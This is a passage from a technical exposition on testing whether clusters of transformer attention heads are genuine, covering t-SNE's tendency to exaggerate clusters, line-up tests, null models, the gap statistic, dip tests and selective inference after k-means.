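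The division helped when Ma and colleagues adapted the model to new tasks. They used each head's type to decide which added tokens it could exchange information with. The combined accuracy score on familiar and new classes was 82.7, compared with 80.7 and 80.9 when they applied a single rule to all heads. This supports treating heads differently by entropy, but it doesn't show that there are three separate kinds of head, because splitting a continuous scale into three convenient bands could bring the same benefit.

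## Choosing the number of clusters from a two-dimensional plot

Most of the checks described so far take the number of clusters, k, as given, but Guan and colleagues chose k from a t-SNE plot of BERT's heads. t-SNE does not try to preserve the width of the gaps between groups, so whether four clumps in the plot mean four clusters in the data depends on how t-SNE produces those gaps.

### How t-SNE draws a plot

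Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, start by turning distances into probabilities. For each head $i$, the algorithm centres a bell curve on its feature vector $x_i$ and computes the probability that $i$ would pick head $j$ as a neighbour:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{l\neq i}\exp\left(-\lVert x_i-x_l\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

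The width $\sigma_i$ determines how far away other heads can be and still count as neighbours of head $i$. The user sets it indirectly, by choosing one perplexity for the whole plot. The perplexity of a head is $2^{H_i}$, where $H_i$ is the entropy of its neighbour probabilities in bits, and it works as a smooth count of neighbours. If there are only three other heads, at distances 1, 2 and 3, and $\sigma_i=1$, the probabilities are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01 and the perplexity is 1.7. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical perplexities.

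The algorithm searches for the $\sigma_i$ that gives each head the chosen perplexity. Heads in sparse regions therefore get wider curves than heads in crowded regions, which removes much of the difference in density before the algorithm draws the plot. The algorithm then combines the values for the two directions between each pair of heads into one, $p_{ij}=(p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$, where $n$ is the number of heads.

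Each head also has a point $y_i$ in the plane. The similarity of two points there follows a different curve:

$$q_{ij}=\frac{\left(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}\left(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}$$

This curve has heavy tails, so it falls off much more slowly than a bell curve. Suppose a head with $\sigma_i=1$ has one neighbour at distance 1 and another at distance 3. The nearer one gets about 55 times the probability of the other. If the plot matches that ratio and the nearer neighbour is 1 unit away, the other must be about 10.4 units away, rather than 3.

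Van der Maaten and Hinton chose heavy tails to solve what they call the crowding problem. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be equally far apart, but in the plane only three can. An earlier version of the method used bell curves in the plane too, and its many weak attractions pulled the points together in the centre, so no gaps formed between natural clusters. The wide gaps in a t-SNE plot are therefore partly a result of the heavy tails.

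The algorithm moves the points to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the $q_{ij}$ match the $p_{ij}$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Two near neighbours drawn far apart have a large $p_{ij}$ and a small $q_{ij}$, so they add a lot to this sum, while two distant heads drawn close together add little. The plot therefore shows which heads are near each other more reliably than it shows long-range structure.

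From a starting arrangement, usually random, the algorithm takes many small steps downhill. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, split each step into an attraction and a repulsion. Point $i$ moves in proportion to

$$\sum_{j}w_{ij}\,(\alpha p_{ij}-q_{ij})\,(y_j-y_i),\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2}$$

The $p_{ij}$ term pulls $i$ towards $j$, and the $q_{ij}$ term pushes it away. The factor $\alpha$ is larger at the beginning of the run and 1 for the rest, a trick called early exaggeration. Van der Maaten and Hinton used $\alpha=4$ for the first 50 steps, and van der Maaten later used 12 for the first 250. The extra attraction pulls neighbours into tight clumps that can still move around one another. When $\alpha$ drops to 1, the clumps spread out into the final plot.

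UMAP works similarly. It builds a weighted graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours, then lays out that graph in the plane. The number of neighbours takes the place of perplexity. According to the review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), the main difference is that UMAP uses stronger attraction, which makes its clusters more compact and pronounced.

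The strength of the attraction can change how many groups a viewer sees. De Bodt and colleagues plotted 3,450 human genomes from 26 populations with UMAP and t-SNE. UMAP produced tighter and larger clusters, such as East Asian or European, while t-SNE produced smaller ones, some of which were single families. Both levels of grouping exist in the data, but a reader who counted clumps would get a different k from each plot.

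### When real clusters appear in the plot

Linderman and Steinerberger proved a theorem about the early exaggeration phase. If the data come in groups, and any two members of a group have at least a certain similarity $p_{ij}$, then each group shrinks exponentially fast into a ball in the plot. The ball's size depends on how much similarity the group's members have with points in other groups, so well-separated groups become tiny. The theorem also covers groupings that are not real clusters, but its bound on the ball's size is then too loose to be informative.

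The proof also requires the product of $\alpha$ and the step size to stay below roughly the number of points. With the widely used values of 12 and 200, the product is 2,400, far more than BERT's 384 heads. The theorem therefore does not strictly cover a plot of them with those settings, although t-SNE may still work well.

Small balls could still land on top of one another. Linderman and Steinerberger consider this extremely unlikely from a random start, and Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, proved that under stronger conditions it does not happen, with high probability. They count a cluster as fully visible if the distance between any two of its points in the plot is at most half the distance from either to any point outside. Every cluster becomes visible in this sense if the data meet three conditions:

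- Within a cluster, no two points are much closer together than is typical for that cluster.
- Squared distances between clusters exceed those within them by a margin that grows with the logarithm of the number of points. The margin also has to be larger when distances within clusters vary more.
- No cluster has fewer than a tenth of the average number of points.

t-SNE can separate round, bell-shaped clusters in $d$ dimensions when their centres are about $d^{1/4}$ standard deviations apart, ignoring logarithmic factors, even though each cluster has a radius of about $d^{1/2}$ standard deviations. A linear projection to two dimensions would merge many such clusters.

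BERT's four types meet the condition on size, since the smallest has 51 heads and a tenth of the average is about ten. The condition on distances is harder to meet. Guan and colleagues cite earlier work that found vast redundancy among heads. Two heads that are near copies of each other are much closer together than heads typically are, so the gaps between types would have to be correspondingly wide.

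A plot can show every cluster and still not determine how many there are. Arora and colleagues show a plot with several clumps that a viewer could divide into three clusters in two equally valid ways. They add that the clusters are unique if none has twice as many points as another. In BERT, the largest type has 131 heads and the smallest 51, a ratio of 2.6, so this guarantee would not apply.

According to all these results, if the data has clusters, the plot will show them. Choosing k from a plot requires the converse, that a plot with four clumps can only come from data with four clusters.

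### The same plot from much weaker clusters

The reverse is false, as Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, showed with a short calculation. Add the same constant $\Delta$ to the squared distance between every pair of points. The neighbour probabilities become

$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2+\Delta)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{l\neq i} e^{-(d_{il}^2+\Delta)/2\sigma_i^2}}=\frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{l\neq i} e^{-d_{il}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

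because the factor $e^{-\Delta/2\sigma_i^2}$ appears in every term and cancels. t-SNE uses the data only through these probabilities, so the possible plots are exactly the same. Multiplying all distances by a constant also changes nothing, since the $\sigma_i$ adjust.

For example, take two groups of points, with every distance equal to 1 within a group and 2 between groups. The silhouette score is 0.50. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the distances to 10.05 and 10.20 and lowers the silhouette score to about 0.015. The groups are now barely separated by this measure, but the t-SNE plot would be exactly the same.

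Bergam and colleagues turn this into a general theorem. Write $\text{t-SNE}_\rho(X)$ for the set of plots at which the algorithm can come to rest, given data $X$ and perplexity $\rho$, and $\bar S(X)$ for the average silhouette of some partition of $X$. For every $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, there is another data set $X_\epsilon$ with

$$\bar S(X_\epsilon)=\epsilon\,\bar S(X)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{t-SNE}_\rho(X_\epsilon)=\text{t-SNE}_\rho(X)\ \text{ for every }\rho$$

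As an extreme case, they show that a plot with two perfectly separated clusters, with a silhouette of 1, can come from data with a silhouette arbitrarily close to zero. Trying several perplexities does not help, because the two data sets give the same plots at every perplexity.

They tested this on a well-known set of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. To build an "impostor" dataset, they shrank all squared distances between cells, added 1 to each, and found points with the resulting distances. The impostor's t-SNE plot was essentially indistinguishable from the original's, but its clusters were much weaker by the silhouette score. UMAP's plots of the two were also qualitatively similar, though the clusters were in different positions.

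Very different plots can also come from almost identical data. With enough shrinking, the impostor of any data set has nearly equal distances between all its points, so the impostors of two quite different data sets are nearly the same as each other. Formally, for any two plots $Y$ and $Y'$ that t-SNE can produce from $n$ points, and any $\epsilon>0$, there are data sets $X$ and $X'$ that lead to $Y$ and $Y'$ respectively and satisfy

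$$1-\epsilon\le\frac{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2}{\lVert x'_i-x'_j\rVert^2}\le1+\epsilon\quad\text{for all pairs}$$

In an example from Bergam and colleagues, t-SNE drew very different plots of 200 points depending on tiny differences in their squared distances, which were all within 1% of one another.

In high dimensions, adding one point can hide the clusters in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two bell-shaped clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated them cleanly. When they added a single point at the overall mean, the clusters disappeared. In that many dimensions, the mean is closer to most points than any other point is, so t-SNE assigns it much of their neighbour probability. A plot of the first two principal components, the directions in which the data vary most, showed both clusters with or without the extra point. UMAP was less sensitive to one such point,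 but several could considerably change the clusters in its plot.

t-SNE also hides outliers, since every point gets neighbours no matter how isolated it is. In a sample of 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent ones with the rest, while principal components kept most of them apart. A few BERT heads that fit none of the four types could likewise appear as ordinary members of a clump.

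### How much this applies to attention heads

These theorems concern what a plot can establish, and they do not show that any particular plot is wrong. The four clumps in BERT's plot may well correspond to four separate clusters. The impostors are deliberately constructed to keep the order of all the distances, so each point has the same nearest neighbour in the original and the impostor. The plot can therefore show which heads resemble each other most, and this will be true of both data sets, but it does not show how much more those heads resemble each other than they resemble the rest.

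The constructions also use many dimensions, in general one fewer than the number of points. In the 20 dimensions available to BERT's heads, at most 21 points can be equally far apart, so 384 heads cannot come close to the extreme cases in the theorems. The single-point attack should also be weaker in 20 dimensions. Bergam and colleagues add that ignoring a constant in the squared distances can help t-SNE show clusters that random noise would otherwise obscure, because in many dimensions such noise adds roughly a constant.

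A more likely problem for attention heads is that t-SNE breaks up continuous variation. Linderman and Steinerberger ran it with default settings on points along a simple line in three dimensions. The random start left parts of the line tangled, and the algorithm could not untangle them. With other values of $\alpha$ and the step size, the early phase recovered the line.

De Bodt and colleagues found something similar in 20,300 cells from primate brain organoids, small lab-grown tissues, sampled as the organoids developed. The cells follow a continuous order in time, which two methods designed for continuous data showed, but UMAP and especially t-SNE highlighted separate clusters. In the plots of human genomes, a child of parents from different continents could appear inside one parent's cluster rather than between the two clusters.

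BERT's dense-and-vertical heads could be a case of this kind. If heads range continuously from dense to vertical, t-SNE might pull those in the middle into clumps. *Cluster and then Embed* (Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne, 2025) reports a related theoretical result by Cai and Ma that when data are only weakly clustered, false clusters can form unless early exaggeration stops soon enough.

A plot that aims to preserve distances would be a useful comparison. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) contains one for BERT's heads, made with multidimensional scaling, which positions points so that distances in the plane match the original ones as closely as possible. The distance between two heads is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their attention weights, summed over many tokens. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. But De Bodt and colleagues found that multidimensional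 scaling often gives a fuzzy cloud when the original distances are all similar, even for data in which t-SNE finds meaningful groups. Clear gaps in both kinds of plot would therefore be more convincing than gaps in only one, but a cloud under multidimensional scaling would not rule out clusters.

### One piece of evidence, not two

Guan and colleagues set k-means to find four clusters because their two-dimensional plot showed four clumps. With k = 5, the same plot would have had five colours, so the match between the number of clumps and the number of colours is not independent evidence for four clusters.

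The borders between the colours are not fully independent evidence either, because k-means and t-SNE both start from the distances between heads and tend to keep near neighbours together. If k-means cut a continuous cloud into four parts, the heads in each part would still mostly be neighbours, so t-SNE would tend to draw four solid patches of colour. Empty space along the colour borders would count in favour of separate types, but t-SNE is prone to exaggerate such gaps.

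K-means even shares t-SNE's blindness to added constants. The squared distances from the $m$ members of a cluster to their centre sum to

$$\sum_{i}\lVert x_i-c\rVert^2=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i}\sum_{l}d_{il}^2$$

where both sums on the right run over the cluster's members. Adding $\Delta$ to every squared distance between different heads raises this by $(m-1)\Delta/2$. Over all clusters, the increase is $(n-k)\Delta/2$, which is the same for every partition into k groups. The best partition therefore stays the best. An impostor with almost no separation would give the same t-SNE plot and the same k-means colours, so the coloured figure could look exactly the same whether the clusters were strong or barely there.

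Linderman and Steinerberger make a similar point about spectral clustering, which groups points using a graph of their similarities. They show that early exaggeration in t-SNE, with suitable settings, behaves like spectral clustering, and they warn against treating the two methods as a "dual verification" of the same clusters.

### Choices behind the plot

Guan and colleagues do not report the perplexity or random seed for their plot, or whether they looked at other plots. A common perplexity of 30 is about 8% of the 384 heads, and the typical range of 5 to 50 is about 1% to 13%. At low perplexities, small chance clumps can look like clusters. The vertical type has 51 heads, so each has only 50 others of its type. At a perplexity of 50, a head's neighbour probability must therefore either be spread evenly over those 50 or go partly to heads of other types.

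Van der Maaten and Hinton describe the method as fairly robust to changes in perplexity. But van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) write in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* that perplexity has a significant effect on the plot, and that published rules of thumb for choosing it sometimes contradict one another.

The seed matters because the algorithm can produce different arrangements from different starting positions. Modern software often starts from the principal components instead of at random, which tends to improve the plot. Starting this way also makes every run alike, so ten identical plots would not show that the arrangement is stable.

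Van der Maaten and Hinton defend running the method several times and keeping the best picture. They argue that visualisation aims to show the structure in the data at hand, not to predict new data. This is reasonable if the researcher already knows the groups and wants to illustrate them clearly. But if the researcher uses the picture to decide how many groups there are, the "best" picture is usually the one with the clearest clumps, and choosing it biases the answer towards finding clusters.

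The number of clusters also depends on who is looking at the plot. People see groups in random scatter, a bias called the clustering illusion. De Bodt and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred plots that "catch the eye", which depended partly on how well the classes separated. Someone who did not know the patterns described in earlier work might have counted three clumps or six.

### Plots as a source of hypotheses

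De Bodt and colleagues still recommend such plots, comparing them to microscopes, which reveal things nobody thought to look for. They mention that plots led them to clusters of retracted papers and to a common precursor of two cell types. Plots also expose duplicated samples, wrong labels and other errors that are hard to see in a table of numbers. Readers who would never download the data can look at a plot and question it.

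They also point out that clustering attracts less criticism than plotting, although it may distort the data more. Sorting heads into four clusters reduces each head to one of four labels. A plot keeps some of the variation within each cluster and can show that a head lies near the edge of its own.

On this view, Guan and colleagues had good reason to draw the plot, and four clumps were a good reason to try k = 4. De Bodt and colleagues draw the line at what comes next. Researchers should test independently whatever a plot suggests, should not use the plot to support definitive claims about the data, and should not run further analysis, including clustering, on its two coordinates. Guan and colleagues followed the last rule, since they ran k-means on the original features. (Breaking it does not always end badly, as Luther and Seung's result for handwritten digits shows, but they had the true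 labels to check against.)

### Testing the picture with a line-up

Statisticians can use the line-up protocol to test whether a viewer is imagining a pattern in a plot. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) describes the procedure. The viewer sees $m$ plots in random order. One shows the real data, and the other $m-1$ show null data, which are generated without the pattern and plotted in the same way. The viewer picks the plot that stands out. If the real data are no different from the null data, the viewer has a $1/m$ chance of picking them. Most line-ups use 19 null plots, so one viewer who picks the real plot gives evidence at the 5% level.

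Showing a line-up to several viewers gives a finer measure than showing it to one. *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) reports a line-up of 20 plots in which 11 of 73 viewers chose the real one, for a p-value of 0.017. If all 73 had guessed independently, between three and four would have been right on average, and the probability of 11 or more being right would have been about 0.001. The published p-value is higher, presumably because the viewers all saw the same plots and one odd-looking plot can attract many of them. Using several line-ups with fresh null data would reduce this problem.

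For BERT's heads, the test could work as follows:

1. Before looking at any plots, fix a list of perplexities, such as 5, 15, 30 and 50, and ten random starts for each. This gives 40 plots of the real heads.
2. Generate many sets of null data that resemble the heads but have no clusters, and plot them with the same settings.
3. Remove all colours, mix the plots, and ask people who do not know the paper to count the groups in each one.
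4. Give other viewers line-ups of 20 plots, all with the same perplexity, and ask which has the most clearly separated groups.

The counts would show how much the answer "four" depends on the settings and the viewer. If people usually see four groups in the real plots at every perplexity, and rarely see any in the null plots, that supports the original reading. If they often count three to five groups in the null plots too, the four clumps in the published plot are not evidence of clusters. The line-up tests only whether the real heads look more clustered than null data, so it cannot determine the number of clusters.

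Removing the colours is essential. *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) notes that giving the real data a different colour from the null data builds the difference into the plot, so the plot can no longer test for it. To test the coloured figure, the researcher would need to run k-means with k = 4 on each null data set separately and colour the four resulting clusters. This would show how convincing a four-coloured plot can look when the data has no clusters.

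The hardest part is generating suitable null data, which the next section describes. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis* (2021) notes that it can be difficult to match the real data in every respect except the one being tested. For instance, if the null heads lacked the skewed features of the real ones, viewers might recognise the real plot by a long tail rather than by its groups. A person can also compare only a limited number of plots, as *Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups to Examine What People Read* (2014) points out, so the counting task would need to be shared among many people.

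### Choosing k in the original space

The researcher should choose k from the 21 features themselves, whatever viewers see in the plot. Using those features, the researcher can compare partitions for a range of k, check whether they nest, and measure the actual gaps between groups. Coda and colleagues also recommend clustering before drawing. They cluster the original data, draw each cluster separately, and then arrange the drawings to preserve the distances between clusters as faithfully as possible. A setting lets the user move the clusters further apart for legibility, so any exaggeration of the distances is deliberate and open.

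One check uses t-SNE's neighbour probabilities without drawing anything. Van der Hoorn and colleagues define the precision of a point as the share of its total neighbour weight that goes to points with the same label:

$$\text{precision}(i)=\frac{\sum_{j\,:\,\text{same label}}p_{ij}}{\sum_{j}p_{ij}}$$

They designed it to find out whether expected groups are missing from a plot because of the data or because of the drawing. With k-means types as labels, it could also show how many of BERT's heads are near a border between types. By a rough calculation, if 384 points were spread evenly along a line, about 56 of them (15%) would have a precision below 0.9 with k = 4 and a perplexity of 30. Almost none would if the points formed four groups separated by wide gaps.

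The measure uses the same probabilities as t-SNE, so adding a constant to all squared distances does not change it. A researcher can use it to check whether the border regions are empty relative to each head's neighbourhood, but would still need the silhouette or another distance-based score to see how far apart the groups are.

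## Testing clusters against data that have none

Data without groups can score well on most of the measures described so far, as the evenly spaced points did. A high score for real heads therefore means little until the researcher knows how comparable heads without clusters would score. Null data provide that reference value, as follows:

1. Choose a model of heads without clusters and fit it to the real heads.
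2. Draw $B$ artificial data sets from the model, each with as many heads as the real one.
3. Run the whole analysis on each set, including any rescaling, the random starts and the rule for choosing k.
4. Count the number $b$ of artificial sets that score at least as high as the real heads, and compute $p=(b+1)/(B+1)$.

If none of 999 artificial sets reaches the real score, the p-value is 0.001. This shows only that the real heads differ from the model that generated the artificial sets, possibly for reasons other than clusters.

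### Building heads without clusters

The easiest way to create null data is to shuffle each of BERT's 21 features separately, randomly reassigning its 384 values among the heads. Every feature keeps its exact distribution, but the correlations between features disappear, and a head's 21 shares no longer sum to one. If each feature has a standard deviation of 0.05, the sum varies from head to head with a standard deviation of about 0.23.

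Shuffling each feature separately removes the correlations between features, which makes the comparison unfair. Suppose the real heads are spread evenly along a line from dense to vertical, with ten features rising along it, ten falling by the same amount, and one constant. Cutting the line into four equal parts removes 94% of the total squared distance to the centre. After shuffling, the heads are spread through a 20-dimensional cube, where four clusters remove only about 8% in a large sample. The real heads therefore look strongly clustered by comparison, although there are no gaps between them.

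A single bell curve with the same means and covariances as the real features keeps both the correlations and the sum. But it is symmetric, so it loses the skew and gives some heads negative attention.

The Dirichlet distribution produces only positive shares that sum to one. It has one parameter $\alpha_j$ for each feature. With $\alpha_0=\sum_j\alpha_j$ and mean shares $m_j=\alpha_j/\alpha_0$, the variances and covariances are

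$$\mathrm{Var}(x_j)=\frac{m_j(1-m_j)}{\alpha_0+1},\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(x_i,x_j)=-\frac{m_im_j}{\alpha_0+1}$$

In a Dirichlet distribution, once the means are fixed, a single number determines all the spreads, and every pair of features is negatively correlated. Real distance windows probably don't behave this way, because a head that attends to distant tokens is likely to put weight on several distant windows. The distribution also concentrates heads along the edges of the space when the $\alpha_j$ are below 1, which can create several separate peaks. This could well happen with BERT, since each $\alpha_j$ would be about 0.82 if all 21 features had a mean of 1/21 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

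A logistic-normal distribution is more flexible. The researcher converts each head's shares to 20 log-ratios, $z_j=\log(x_j/x_{21})$, fits one bell curve to them, draws new values and converts them back:

$$x_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{1+\sum_{l=1}^{20}e^{z_l}},\qquad x_{21}=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l=1}^{20}e^{z_l}}$$

The fit has 230 parameters, which 384 heads can support. It keeps the constraint and the correlations between log-ratios, and it allows skewed shares.

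| Null data | Shares sum to one | Correlations | Distribution of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature shuffled | No | Lost | Exact |
| One bell curve | Yes, but some are negative | Kept | Loses its skew |
| Dirichlet | Yes | All negative | Keeps its mean, but not its own spread |
| Logistic-normal | Yes | Kept between log-ratios | Roughly right if the log-ratios are bell-shaped |

Even the logistic-normal distribution needs checking, because one peak in the log-ratios can become two peaks in the shares. With two shares that are equal on average, this happens when the variance of the log-ratio exceeds 2. The researcher should therefore confirm that the artificial heads have no gaps in the space where k-means runs, and that their means, spreads and correlations resemble those of the real heads.

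A well-fitted null can also score differently from real data that have no clusters. Four clusters remove about 88% of the squared distance on a line with a bell-shaped density and about 94% on an evenly spread line. With enough heads, a test could detect that difference and reject the null, although neither line has clusters. It is safer to use several kinds of null data, including a flat continuum, and to claim clusters only if the real heads score higher than all of them.

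### The gap statistic

The gap statistic, which Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie introduced in 2001, applies this comparison to the k-means error. Let $W_k$ be the total squared distance from the real heads to their cluster centres, and $W^{*}_{kb}$ the same quantity for artificial set $b$. Then

$$\mathrm{Gap}(k)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\log W^{*}_{kb}-\log W_k$$

The gap is large when k clusters fit the real heads much better than they fit the null data. The usual rule picks the smallest k for which

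$$\mathrm{Gap}(k)\ \ge\ \mathrm{Gap}(k+1)-s_{k+1},\qquad s_k=\mathrm{sd}_k\sqrt{1+1/B}$$

where $\mathrm{sd}_k$ is the standard deviation of $\log W^{*}_{kb}$ over the artificial sets. The gap statistic can also pick k = 1.

The table applies the formula to two sets of nine points from earlier sections. For simplicity, the reference is a large sample spread evenly over a line, for which $W_k$ is proportional to $1/k^2$. Each entry is the increase in the gap over its value at k = 1.

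| Points | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9, evenly spaced | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 1, 2, 3, 11, 12, 13, 16, 17, 18 | 0.72 | 1.89 | 1.60 |

The gap hardly changes for the even points, whereas for the grouped points it has a clear peak at three.

The original method draws the null data uniformly from a box around the real data, or from one aligned with the principal components. The first box has the same weakness as shuffling. For the continuum from dense to vertical, the gap against a 20-dimensional cube would rise by about 2.7 between k = 1 and k = 4, more than for the three real groups in the table. It would also keep rising after k = 4, a sign that the reference is wrong. For attention heads, logistic-normal data can replace the box without changing the formula.

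### Looking for a dip between two centres

The gap statistic doesn't examine the space between clusters. To do that for two clusters with centres $c_1$ and $c_2$, the researcher can project their heads onto the line joining the centres:

$$t_i=\frac{(x_i-c_1)\cdot(c_2-c_1)}{\lVert c_2-c_1\rVert^2}$$

The first centre is then at 0, the second at 1 and the border at 0.5. If the two groups are separate, few heads should lie near 0.5, so the distribution of $t$ should have two peaks with a dip between them.

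The dip test, published by Hartigan and Hartigan in 1985, measures how far a distribution is from having a single peak. If $F(x)$ is the share of heads with values up to $x$, the dip is

$$D=\min_{G}\ \max_x\ |F(x)-G(x)|$$

where $G$ ranges over all distributions with a single peak. The p-value is the probability that a sample of the same size from a uniform distribution would have a dip at least as large. Because the uniform distribution is the hardest single-peaked case, the test rarely gives false alarms on bell-shaped data, but it can miss shallow dips.

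Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2022), in *Post-clustering difference testing*, apply the dip test to one feature at a time. They argue that clustering may create a difference in means but cannot create a continuum, so a feature with a single peak across two clusters does not separate them. They also note that many weak differences can add up. With 100 observations, a difference of one standard deviation in each of 50 features makes two groups visible on the first principal component, though no single feature shows a dip. Projecting onto the line between the centres combines the features, and here the centres are $\sqrt{50}\approx 7$ standard deviations apart.

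However, k-means chose that line using the same heads, and it chose one along which they separate well. The effect is visible at the border. Moving a head $x$ from cluster 2, with $m_2$ heads, to cluster 1, with $m_1$, changes the total squared distance by

$$\frac{m_1}{m_1+1}\lVert x-c_1\rVert^2-\frac{m_2}{m_2-1}\lVert x-c_2\rVert^2$$

This can never be negative in the best partition. But it would be negative for a head on the border, where the two distances are equal, so the best partition always has an empty strip there. (Guan and colleagues cite a version of k-means by Hartigan and Wong that checks for moves of this kind.) For two clusters of 96 heads cut from a round bell-shaped cloud in 20 dimensions, the strip is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation wide. With 20 heads in each cluster, it would be about four times as wide.

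The researcher can correct for this by repeating the whole procedure, from k-means to the dip, on null data and comparing the dip in the real data with the dips in the null data. The researcher can also find the line using half of the heads and test the other half on it.

### Double dipping

Many researchers simply cluster the data, then test whether the clusters differ on the features they used for clustering. This double dipping makes ordinary p-values invalid, because the algorithm has already grouped the data by differences in those features.

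Take 149 draws from one bell curve with standard deviation 1 and cut them at the mean, into groups of 74 and 75. The average of the upper half of a bell curve is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80$, so the two means are about 1.60 apart. Each half has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-2/\pi}\approx 0.60$. An ordinary t-test then gives

$$t\approx\frac{1.60}{0.60\sqrt{1/74+1/75}}\approx 16$$

with a p-value below $10^{-30}$. More data make the problem worse, since $t$ is about $1.32\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ draws. The arithmetic is correct and the two halves do have different means, but any bell curve would give the same result.

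Hivert and colleagues show the effect in measurements of female Gentoo penguins, which share a species and a sex. They divided the birds into three clusters and compared each pair of clusters on four body measurements. Nine of the 12 comparisons were significant by t-test, but none were by the dip test or by two tests that correct for the clustering.

### The ANOVA on heads in protein models

Pomerants and colleagues used a test of this kind to check that their three clusters of heads were distinct. For each of the nine features, they ran a Welch ANOVA, which tests whether groups have the same mean without assuming equal variances. All nine features gave p < 0.01 in both ESM-3 and ESM-C.

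These results would be unsurprising even if the heads had no types. With 149 heads in three groups, an ordinary ANOVA reaches p < 0.01 once the groups explain about 6% of a feature's variance. If k-means cuts a long bell-shaped cloud into three along its main direction, the clusters explain about 81% of the variance in that direction. Any feature whose correlation with that direction is at least 0.28 will reach p < 0.01. Even in a round cloud of nine uncorrelated features, three clusters explain about 12% of the average feature's variance, although some features may fall below 6%.

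The group means are more informative than the p-values. The table gives four of them for ESM-3.

| Cluster | Heads | Induction score | Relative-position score | Amino-acid bias | Context sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative-position | 99 | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.043 | 0.080 |
| Amino-acid-biased | 43 | 0.045 | 0.817 | 0.128 | 0.283 |
| Induction | 7 | 0.650 | 0.667 | 0.041 | 0.761 |

The induction score runs from 0 to 1. It combines how much a head attends to the matching place in the other copy of a repeated segment with how strongly it promotes the amino acid it attends to most. Since no score is negative, the averages mean that at most 14 of the other 142 heads can reach 0.3, and the real number may be much lower. The seven induction heads average 0.650. The pattern is the same in ESM-C, where the 12 induction heads average 0.493 and the other clusters average 0.026 and 0.041.

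The induction heads may well be a distinct group, since the difference is large and recurs in a second model, but the averages can't rule out a single skewed distribution with a long, thin tail. The dip test would not help either, because a group of 7 among 149 can add at most half of 7/149, or about 0.023, to the dip, and the 5% threshold for a sample of that size is around 0.04. A plot of all 149 induction scores would show whether a gap separates the top seven from the rest, and skewed data without clusters would show how often a gap that wide arises by chance.

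The other two clusters are harder to assess because their averages differ much less on most features. Splitting a continuous range of heads in two could produce clusters like these.

### Selective inference after k-means

A test can correct for double dipping by taking into account how the groups came about. This approach is called selective inference. Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, apply it to the distance between two centres. Their test works as follows:

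1. Assume that each head $i$ has its own unknown mean vector $\mu_i$, and that its $q$ features are independent bell-curve draws around that mean with the same known standard deviation $\sigma$. Heads are also independent of one another.
2. Run k-means, and pick two of the resulting clusters, $C_1$ and $C_2$, with $m_1$ and $m_2$ heads. The null hypothesis is that the heads in both have the same average mean:

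$$H_0:\ \frac{1}{m_1}\sum_{i\in C_1}\mu_i=\frac{1}{m_2}\sum_{i\in C_2}\mu_i$$

3. Measure the distance $\phi_{\text{obs}}$ between the two centres.
4. Imagine sliding the two clusters towards or away from each other along the line joining their centres, with everything else fixed. Find the set $S$ of distances at which k-means would give the same assignments as before, at every iteration.
5. Compute the p-value using only those distances:

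$$p=P\left(\phi\ge\phi_{\text{obs}}\ \middle|\ \phi\in S\right),\qquad \phi\sim\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{m_1}+\tfrac{1}{m_2}}\ \chi_q$$

Here $\chi_q$ is the distribution of the length of a vector of $q$ independent standard normal draws. Conditioning on $S$ means that the test compares the observed distance only with data sets that would have led the researcher to test the same two clusters. Finding $S$ requires solving one quadratic inequality for each head, cluster and iteration, which a computer does quickly.

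In Chen and Witten's illustration, 30 points come from three groups of ten in two dimensions, with $\sigma=1$. Two of the k-means centres are 4.37 apart, and k-means gives the same clusters at any distance above 3.59. If both clusters have ten points, the ordinary p-value is $e^{-4.37^2/0.4}$, or about $2\times10^{-21}$, and the selective one is

$$p=e^{-(4.37^2-3.59^2)/0.4}\approx 2\times10^{-7}$$

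The evidence is weaker than it first appeared but still strong. At a distance of 3.60, the ordinary p-value would be about $10^{-14}$, but the selective p-value would be 0.84, because k-means would not have found these clusters at a much smaller distance.

Chen and Witten tested the method on 3,000 simulated data sets without clusters, each with 150 points and 2, 10, 50 or 100 features. They ran k-means with k = 3 and compared a random pair of clusters. The ordinary p-values were far too small for every number of features, while the selective ones were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 5% fell below 0.05, as they should. In another 200,000 data sets with three real groups and ten features, the test detected differences more often as the groups moved farther apart. Some of the missed differences were due to k-means itself, which never recovered the groups exactly when they were two or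 three standard deviations apart with $\sigma=1$.

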